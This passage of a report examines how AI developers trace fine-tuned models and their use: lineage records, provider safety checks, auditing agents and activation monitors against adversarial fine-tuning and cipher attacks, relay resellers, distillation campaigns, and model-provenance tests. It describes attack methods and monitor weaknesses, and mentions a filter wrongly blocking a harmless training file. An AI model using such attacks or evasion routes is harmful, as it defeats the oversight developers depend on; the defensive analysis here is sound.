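| Upload | A hash of the file, who uploaded it, where the examples came from, and any model that helped write them |
| Screening | The result, the categories flagged and the version of the filter |
| Training | The job ID, the exact model it started from, the method, the settings and the random seed |
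| Safety evaluation | The score and threshold in each category, and the version of the tests |
| Release | The model ID, the checkpoint behind it and who approved its use |
| Use | Which products called the model and when, later test results, and incidents |
| Retirement | The shutdown date, the replacement, and where the company stores the files and test results |

Keeping this record gets harder when one job starts from the result of another, which OpenAI allows. If the company retrains its tutor every term, starting from the previous version, the tutor has learned from four files after four terms, but the latest job's record would name only one of them. Each job can also leave three usable checkpoints, so the company may have up to 12 versions to tell apart. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft creates another checkpoint that the customer can use after a safety evaluation.

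The tutoring company normally has to trust that the provider trained on the right file and still runs the right model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system in which the provider keeps records that let a customer verify parts of this work. In the best configurations, recording slowed answers by around 10%. The records for each request typically took up 1 to 5 megabytes and took 5 to 30 seconds to verify. The company's 3 million monthly requests would produce 3 to 15 terabytes of records. Verifying a month's requests one after another would take at least 174 days, so the company could check only a sample.

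### What the safety checks test

OpenAI tests a finished model in 13 categories. Hate, sensitive data, self-harm and sexual content have two categories each. The other five are threatening harassment, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, illegal acts, propaganda and violence.

Each category has its own pass threshold, which OpenAI's guide doesn't give. If too many of the model's test answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can also retrieve the details through the API, which makes them easy to copy into a lineage record.

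Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud. Before training, Microsoft scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and refuses to release it if harmful answers are too frequent. If either check fails, the customer learns which categories caused the failure and doesn't pay for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds.

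Microsoft records only whether a model is deployable and doesn't store training data in connection with these checks. This protects the customer's privacy but results in poor lineage records, because a model that barely passed has the same entry as one that passed easily.

Checks like these can also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models, although GPT-3.5 had accepted the same file. The developer had run every example through OpenAI's moderation model with a very low threshold, and it flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model had failed the evaluation after the same dataset had previously passed. The reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, which suggests the fault was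 in OpenAI's system.

The rejected file is a less certain case because we have only the developer's word that it was harmless. OpenAI may also have good reason to be stricter with more capable models. But its error message listed two possible reasons (too many examples that break the rules, or an attempt to train forbidden outputs) without specifying which applied, so the developer could only guess what to change.

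The opposite error is harder to notice, because training data can look harmless and still produce a harmful model.

### An AI auditor that reads the training file

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job before release. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run safety tests and write code. Once it had enough evidence, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

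Researchers tested an auditing agent on eight models fine-tuned with different attacks from earlier research and five fine-tuned on ordinary data. They ran more than 1,400 audits, giving the agent different sets of tools. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and it caught each type of attack at least some of the time. At the same false positive rate, an agent with only a standard safety test caught 19.4%, and one that could only read the training file caught 23.1%. Combining tools probably helps because the agent can use what it reads in the training file to decide how to test the model.

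Suppose a developer receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. That number of jobs is plausible, since OpenAI has reported that customers trained hundreds of thousands of models on the service it launched in August 2023. The agent would catch about six of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 of the others, so its precision would be about 5% by the same base-rate formula as for requests.

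Low precision is less of a problem here than in monitoring requests. At an hour per flagged job, one person could review all 106 in under three weeks. But if the developer automatically blocked every flagged job, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop six dishonest ones, and would still miss four others.

The estimate of 100 false alarms is uncertain because the 1% false positive rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. Egler and colleagues audited each of the five harmless models 20 times with all the tools. If those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which would mean between about three and 540 false alarms in 10,000 jobs. Repeated audits of the same five models aren't independent, so the uncertainty is even greater.

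Detection also depends on the threshold. For an agent with all the tools, a threshold strict enough to remove the single false alarm reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. An agent with fewer tools detected 45.3% with no false alarms. That agent seems a better choice for a developer that doesn't want to lose honest customers.

Egler and colleagues also had a lead agent review ten separate audits and then do its own investigation. This caught 49.4% without a false alarm, even though the agents could only read the file and question the models. A single audit cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job, so the whole team would probably cost about a tenth as much as the job.

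Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. One model, trained on harmless text in Kashmiri, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. So a customer who means no harm can still make a model less safe by fine-tuning it. The developer should probably tell such a customer what the agent found and offer them a chance to fix it.

Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind today's best models. An agent built on one of those would probably catch more, but attackers have better models too. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, though they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

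### Signals from inside the model

A developer can also check for harmful requests while people use the model. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that estimates whether a request is harmful from the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the request. The activations may reveal a meaning that isn't obvious from the text.

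To test the monitor, they created CIFR, a benchmark of harmless and harmful fine-tuning jobs, and ran the jobs on the downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B. The harmful jobs all belong to one family of attacks. The monitor was more than 99% accurate on most of the test sets. Its lowest accuracy was 96.8%, on an attack that wasn't in its training data. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks only the text, caught almost none of the disguised requests.

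That 99% isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the monitor evaluates single requests and the agent evaluates whole fine-tuning jobs. A developer could use both, and the monitor might catch misuse of the four malicious models the agent missed.

False alarms would also be a problem for the monitor. Its lowest accuracy on the models trained for ordinary purposes was 99.6%. If all the errors were false alarms, the tutoring company's 3 million monthly requests would produce about 12,000 of them, so the developer would need a second check. Youstra and colleagues didn't test the monitor against attackers who adapt to it.

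Most outside auditors cannot read a model's activations because they lack access to its internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) offers them a method that requires neither the weights nor the training file. The auditor sends the same prompts, covering many possible tasks, to the base model and the fine-tuned model, then compares the probabilities the two models assign to possible next words. The first stage, which aims to find the task that someone tampered with, requires only the five most likely candidates at each position.

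This method addresses a different danger, that someone has slipped biased material into the training data, possibly without the deployer knowing. A school authority might use it, without asking the company for its files, to check whether anyone had slanted the tutor's history lessons. But the method assumes that the auditor's list of tasks includes the affected one. Auditors also need access to both models, so they can't compare them after the base model is retired.

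### The same training, a different score

Safety scores for fine-tuned models vary more than a pass or fail implies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 checkpoints of models fine-tuned from small versions of Llama and Mistral. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share it followed.

Some of these models differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one model followed 73% of the unsafe instructions and another followed 82%, a difference of about 40 instructions. If a developer's threshold fell between two such scores, a deployer could pass or fail by luck. Testing the same model again also gave a different score, because a model's output is usually partly random.

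Ordinary fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base, even though the training data contained nothing about safety. When Fraser and colleagues instead trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness increased much less. This suggests that the unfamiliar content caused most of the increase. A deployer whose examples are very unlike the model's usual answers may therefore have more reason to test for lost safeguards, even if every example is harmless.

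These models were small, and larger ones may give steadier scores. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found a similar problem with the defences, whose effectiveness depends heavily on the training settings. A developer should at least test borderline models more than once and keep the scores.

It should also keep a record of failed attempts. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and a company acting in good faith retrains it with a new seed each time it fails. After five attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A record of only the successful job would leave out the failures that came before it.

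### Why OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the right to create jobs on 6 January 2027.

According to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI explained in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. This is plausible for a company like the tutor, which could now describe its teaching style in the standing instructions. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer on OpenAI's forum suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. Both explanations could be true, since a service with fewer uses is harder to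 justify funding. The email, as Sawers quotes it, doesn't mention safety.

Customers' existing fine-tuned models will also shut down soon. OpenAI announced on 14 October that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with everything fine-tuned from them. In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* still listed a few other models as trainable, but OpenAI had scheduled their fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October. If a customer starts a fine-tuning job on the last permitted day, the resulting model will therefore run for at most eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity afterwards.

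In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another expected six months' notice before the shutdown. OpenAI's policy also sets six months as the minimum for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but OpenAI gave three months and listed no reason. Customers evidently don't control how long their fine-tuned models run, although OpenAI told them in 2024 that the models "remain entirely under your control".

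Retiring a model also destroys evidence, because nobody can rerun a disputed prompt on it. Before then, the company should save its training files, settings, safety results and the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions. Some evidence may already be gone, because OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November.

### Where deployers can still fine-tune

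Microsoft keeps the same base models available for longer. In June 2026 it planned to let customers run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts them down. Existing customers could continue to train new versions until at least April 2027. These dates can change. In February davevoutila gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for fine-tuned GPT-4o, and by June it was 1 October. Microsoft also offers some customers *reinforcement fine-tuning* of GPT-5, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the better ones. Microsoft (2026) describes access as gated.

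In May, Sawers reported that Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon still offered it for Claude. Deployers can also fine-tune downloadable models on their own machines, or use a service that trains such a model and lets them download the weights. Microsoft, however, doesn't let customers download the models they fine-tune for its serverless service.

The options leave different records behind:

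| Option | Records of the training | Records of later use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until January 2027 | OpenAI has the file, the job record and the safety results | OpenAI's logs, under the model's ID |
| OpenAI models at Microsoft | Microsoft has the job record and the safety verdict | Microsoft's logs |
| Claude at Amazon, Gemini at Google | The cloud company has the job record | The cloud company's logs |
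| A service that lets customers take the weights | The service has the job record | Only the deployer's own logs, once the model has left |
| A downloadable model on the deployer's machines | Only what the deployer keeps | Only the deployer's own logs |
| Standing instructions, without fine-tuning | None, because there is no training | The developer's or host's logs, including the instructions |

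OpenAI's decision may therefore have mixed effects on traceability. Customers that switch to standing instructions no longer create a training file or a separate model to audit, though OpenAI can still see their instructions and requests. But others that need fine-tuning may move to downloadable models, and OpenAI can't see how they train or use those. Voss of the software company Arize, quoted by Sawers, thinks a small elite of companies is training models more than ever while everyone else works on prompts and tools. If Voss is right, the customers who leave may be the ones who change their models the most.

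Whether the weights leave the platform affects control as well as records. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes safeguards inside a model from those around it. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse, but it doesn't remove a separate moderation filter, a limit on requests or the provider's power to suspend an account. A customer that runs the model on its own servers decides whether to have any such controls, and may take on legal duties (covered in the section on law).

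Even then, a record can travel with the model. Many fine-tuning methods produce an *adapter*, a small file of changes to apply to the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests signing adapters cryptographically, so that a recipient can check where an adapter came from and whether anyone has altered it. Suppose the tutoring company passes its adapter to a school group. A valid signature would show that the file is the company's, but not whether the tutor is safe. The group could also remove the signature before passing the adapter on.

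## Detecting access and models passed on without permission

The school group got its unsigned adapter from a company that had made it openly. But people also use models through strangers' accounts, and some companies train rival models on those models' answers. In these cases, the developer's records may lead to the wrong person or to nobody.

### Many strangers behind one account

A relay reseller forwards strangers' requests through its own accounts. Suppose one has 50 accounts and 1,000 customers. It gives each customer a separate key and sends each request through whichever account is free, so the developer sees only 50 customers. Any one account may carry requests from hundreds of people, and one person's requests may be spread across all 50 accounts. Grouping flagged requests by sender, which found the tutoring company's two worst offenders, doesn't work here. The reseller could send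 safety identifiers, but it has no reason to help.

Much of the demand comes from China, where the big American developers don't allow their models to be used. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and that prices go as low as 10% of Anthropic's.

Resellers can charge so little because many of them pay little for access. Okta's study *Free tokens for sale* (August 2026) describes one service that told its customers it pooled accounts with free promotional credit. Other resellers use stolen cards and keys, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

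Some may also sell their customers' conversations as training data. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* points out that Qian's research did not confirm systematic harvesting. Anthropic has since said that the training data of the Chinese company SenseTime included Claude conversations bought from data vendors. This makes it more credible that such a trade exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

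### Counting relays

The largest count comes from the security firm Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the market grew eightfold, because a longer search also finds more relays. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) uses the earlier figure, and *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) uses the later one.

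Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related open-source programs, so the count provides little information about resellers who use other software. It also measures the number of servers, not businesses or customers, and one reseller may run many servers.

Team Cymru looked more closely at a cluster of servers in the US. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there and uploaded about 14 terabytes. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it could also fit ordinary programming, since coding agents often resend long files and get short answers back. The researchers couldn't tell which it was because they couldn't read the prompts.

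Okta's study was much smaller but found user counts for two services. Its researchers identified more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. One had left a status page open to anyone, and the page listed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service exposed a similar page, with fewer than 1,000 users. These are the operators' own counts, and the share of active users at the first service seems suspiciously high unless "active" just means that an account is still open.

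The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspects have Chinese links rose in the days after American developers released new models. Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm why.

Feldman's 2026 Lawfare investigation, *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. It opens in a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* attributes the same detail to one occupant of the building, so the count is better read as an anecdote than as a measurement.

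This evidence makes it fairly clear that the market is large and operates openly. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people use it.

### What people do with resold access

Most buyers of resold access probably want help with code or coursework, but the few who intend harm get the same anonymity. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

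Anthropic's threat report describes a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could help people weaken such a virus or strengthen one. A developer would want to know who was asking and where they worked to judge which was more likely, but the relay had removed that information.

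Bans on relays often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access from regions Anthropic doesn't serve, but the operator was back within days.

When a thief uses a stolen key, the records lead to the victim. In one case from the same report, criminals stole AI keys while breaking into companies and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves also look for AI services that companies have left open on the internet. Attempts to exploit such a service begin within hours of it appearing in scan results, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

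Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire quickly. Okta sells products that do this, but the recommendation seems right. If the tutoring company's server gets a new token every hour, a stolen one works for at most an hour, so a reseller can't easily sell it as a monthly plan. The company still has to protect whatever secret its server uses to request the tokens.

### Mythos at a contractor

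On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws largely by itself. Anthropic gave access only to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and around 40 other organisations. A small group unconnected to any of them gained unauthorised access the same day.

The group belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, says the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. The group also seems to have had help from someone employed by an Anthropic contractor. Members kept using the model and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

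Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a contractor's environment and had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted a day later that the full scope was still unclear and that nobody had publicly identified the contractor.

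Anthropic didn't say in its statement whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. If it hadn't, this was a serious failure of tracing, because the model probably had fewer permitted users than almost any other. The likely explanation is that Anthropic vetted the contractor but not the individuals using its access. Requests from the contractor's environment would then look legitimate unless someone also checked who was sending them. The group described its motive as curiosity, but someone who wanted to break into a hospital's computer systems could have used the same gap.

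Developers could require partners to give each employee a separate login tied to a physical device, and to include that employee's code in every request. The developer could then notice if a new user suddenly appeared or if one employee seemed to be working at all hours. A contractor that tests models for several developers might resist the extra work, though it seems worthwhile for a model like Mythos.

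### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and some let customers do it too. It becomes a tracing problem when a company covertly distils a rival's model, because part of the model's capability leaves the rival's servers with the answers.

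On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. The requests focused on Claude's strengths, such as coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

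The September threat report adds more companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; allegedly ran its own relay through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
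| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ, so the table is a poor guide to who copied most.

*Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked the three companies accused in February for comment. None had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government responded in September, after the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*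 (Chen and Li, 2026).

Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the use of fake accounts and the breach of its terms. It says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, infrastructure and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues for export controls against China in the same post. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, but OpenAI is a competitor too.

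Evidence of copying doesn't show how much it contributed to the quality of the Chinese models, because a company could collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that in July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by copying, several researchers objected that there was no evidence for it. The totals are also somewhat uncertain, because relays mix several customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

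### Patterns across accounts

A single account in such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic found that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account therefore sent under six requests per day on average, and many programmers would send more than that in a morning.

What gives the accounts away is how much they have in common. According to Anthropic, these signs revealed coordination:

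- variations of one prompt, arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts
- requests concentrated on a few skills that are valuable for training
- accounts that shared payment methods
- traffic that rose and fell together, as if someone were spreading a load

Each sign is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to one relay network. Half of the network's accounts use a particular prompt template, and so do 1% of all other accounts, perhaps because it comes from a popular coding guide. Searching for the template finds 500 network accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 5% of the accounts found belong to the network.

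A second sign could be a payment method shared with accounts that seem unrelated. If 40% of the network's accounts have this sign, compared with 0.2% of the others, searching for both signs finds 200 network accounts and about 20 innocent ones, which raises precision to 91%. The developer misses the network's other 800 accounts, but investigators can look for what else the 200 have in common and use that to find the rest.

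As with the two classifiers, this works only if innocent accounts don't tend to show both signs together. A university might pay for a whole class with one card and set every student the same exercise. If 10% of the innocent accounts with the template also shared a payment method, the search would catch about 1,000 of them and precision would fall to 17%. The developer should check for an ordinary explanation before banning anyone.

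Finding the whole network matters because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against all of them. It also requires identity checks for accounts that show signs of resale, and shares technical details with other developers and cloud companies. Team Cymru has given AI companies the addresses of the relays it found.

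### Is this the model it claims to be?

Customers can also be deceived about which model they are using. Okta warns that a reseller may advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Those customers included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, who had no way of knowing that internal code and live passwords were going to Anthropic.

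Someone outside can test for such swaps by comparing answers statistically. Suppose the tutoring company pays a cheap provider for a downloadable model. It sends the provider a set of prompts, several times each, and sends the same prompts to a copy of the model on its own machine. It then measures how similar the answers are:

difference = *S*(provider, provider) + *S*(own, own) − 2 × *S*(provider, own)

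Here *S* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, drawn from the sets in brackets. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, so the difference is close to zero.

The difference between the two sets of answers won't be exactly zero even if the models are the same, because models answer partly at random. So the company shuffles the answers between the two sets thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the company concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, this conclusion will be wrong about one time in 20.

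In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that uses a model's answers to detect whether it has been changed. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected 77.4% of the changes they made to a model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the versions Meta had published. At the test's false alarm rate of one in 20, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. But a difference doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money or added its own instructions.

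Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of failing an honest provider, and the company tests 20 honest providers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company should repeat a failed test with new prompts before accusing anyone.

A Kimi or DeepSeek customer could in principle have caught the alleged swaps this way where the developer had published the model's weights for comparison, but it might have been hard in practice. Anthropic says that DeepSeek forwarded only selected requests that came through certain coding tools, so a customer who sent test prompts any other way would have reached the real DeepSeek model and found nothing wrong.

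### Testing for descent

It is harder to show that one model *descends* from another, meaning that somebody made it by training the parent model's weights further. That training should make the two models' answers differ, so a test for identical models does not work. A descent test instead checks whether the suspect model resembles the supposed parent more than unrelated models do.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another using only the models' outputs. They measured how often the suspect model and its supposed parent chose the same next word, and compared this with how often the suspect agreed with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the parent-child pairs the test identified were real, and it found 80–90% of the real pairs. These models had at most 4 billion parameters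 (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have.

Precision would be lower in a search through mostly unrelated models. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 20 descend from its own, with a test that catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 17 descendants and 49 unrelated models. These results are good enough for choosing which models to investigate, but far too weak for a lawsuit.

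Unauthorised distillation is even harder to prove from outside. The rival starts from its own weights and learns only from the original model's answers, so a descent test may detect little. A model that identifies itself as Claude isn't good evidence either, because Claude's conversations are widely available online and any developer may have collected some by accident.

### Cursor and Kimi

The best-known discovery of an undisclosed base model came from a visible model ID and required no statistical analysis. In March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2, and its announcement didn't mention that the model was built on another developer's. Within days a user noticed a model ID containing the name Kimi in Cursor's traffic. Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from Moonshot.

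Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and that the two now performed very differently on benchmarks. That may be true, but a model can score differently from the one it was built on, and that much further training would probably also make tests of a model's origin less reliable. If Cursor had renamed the model, outsiders might have had little evidence of where it came from.

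Moonshot's licence lets companies build commercial products on Kimi K2.5, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Cursor was reportedly earning about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, which would put it well above the revenue threshold. Cursor said it had complied with the licence. Moonshot agreed, saying Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, in an authorised commercial partnership. Neither company explained whether the partnership removed the duty to display the name. A co-founder of Cursor conceded that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

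So this was probably not unauthorised use, but it shows how little a customer may know about a model's origins when the developer doesn't volunteer them. Even when models are published, few people trace their origins far back. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the first group and 31.4% of the second traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

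A month before Composer 2 launched, Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic did not claim in its post that any of those answers were used to train Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's parent model. If some were, Composer 2 also derives partly from Claude, and neither the licence nor the model ID would have shown that.

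## Deployments the developer cannot see into

Anthropic found networks of relay accounts by comparing requests across thousands of accounts, which it could do because the requests reached its servers and it stored them for a while. In three kinds of deployment, the developer has no such records. A host may run the model and not share the traffic with the developer. A customer may have an agreement for zero data retention. Or a government may run the model on an isolated network that the developer's staff can't log in to.

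The developer's rules still apply in all three, but it has to rely on somebody else to find out whether anyone is following them.

### What a host passes on

Suppose the tutoring company gets its model through Microsoft's cloud instead of directly from the developer. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of its AI portal, Microsoft doesn't share the company's prompts and answers with the developer, though it may share contact details and usage volume. The developer might then know roughly how much the company uses the model, but not what pupils ask it.

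In a separate post on security, Microsoft says its AI platforms have no live connection to the developers, including close partners such as OpenAI. A developer that wanted to block one pupil there would have to ask Microsoft or the tutoring company to do it.

If content filtering is on, Microsoft itself screens prompts and answers in real time for certain kinds of harmful content. This could catch a pupil asking how to build a bomb, but it is a poor way to enforce the developer's more specific rules. For example, a school might skip the human review that Anthropic requires in cheating cases, and the text of its request would still look harmless. Customers can also have Microsoft put a model on dedicated machines that the customers manage, in which case Microsoft does even less of the monitoring.

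Usage volume is weak evidence of how a deployer is using its access. If the tutoring company's traffic rose from 3 million requests a month to 30 million, the developer might suspect resale, but a contract with a large school authority could cause the same increase.

Claude customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds are in a similar position, except that Anthropic requires storage and automated checks for its most capable models on every platform. Google Cloud also stores the traffic of several OpenAI models. Deployers therefore can't rely on a host's general privacy promise and should check the terms for each model. The developers seem to have decided that their strongest models are too risky to run unmonitored on someone else's servers, at least for commercial customers.

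### Checking requests without keeping them

Under zero data retention, the developer may still run the model itself, so its classifiers can scan each request as it arrives and block it. But the developer cannot review requests later.

Under zero data retention, the classifier that screened the tutoring company's requests would still flag the same ones, and a second automatic check could run straight away. But no reviewer could read the flagged questions the next morning and see that most were chemistry homework. The developer also couldn't search May's traffic for a new kind of misuse it discovered in June.

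The developer could avoid some of this loss by keeping a count of flags for each safety identifier, without storing any text. The two pupils who sent all the harmful requests would still stand out, and the developer could ask the company to look them up in its own logs. This works only if the zero-retention agreement allows such counts and the company keeps logs. If neither the developer nor the company stores the text, nobody can find out what the pupils asked.

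Customers have good reasons to want this arrangement. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let a supplier keep confidential information about its patients or clients for 30 days. Anthropic's limited exception for the Fable models is a compromise, because the customers who receive it have at least told Anthropic who they are.

### Claude on classified networks

The third arrangement leaves the developer with the least information. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through a platform run by Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for the military. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

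Anthropic later had to explain in court how much it could see and control there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the following among the undisputed or unrebutted facts:

- Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts.
- A monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.
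- Anthropic can't alter a deployed model or shut it down.
- The model can't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new version to replace it, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use.
- The usage policy is purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, also told the court that even an update needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider, which AI News (2026) identifies as Amazon Web Services.

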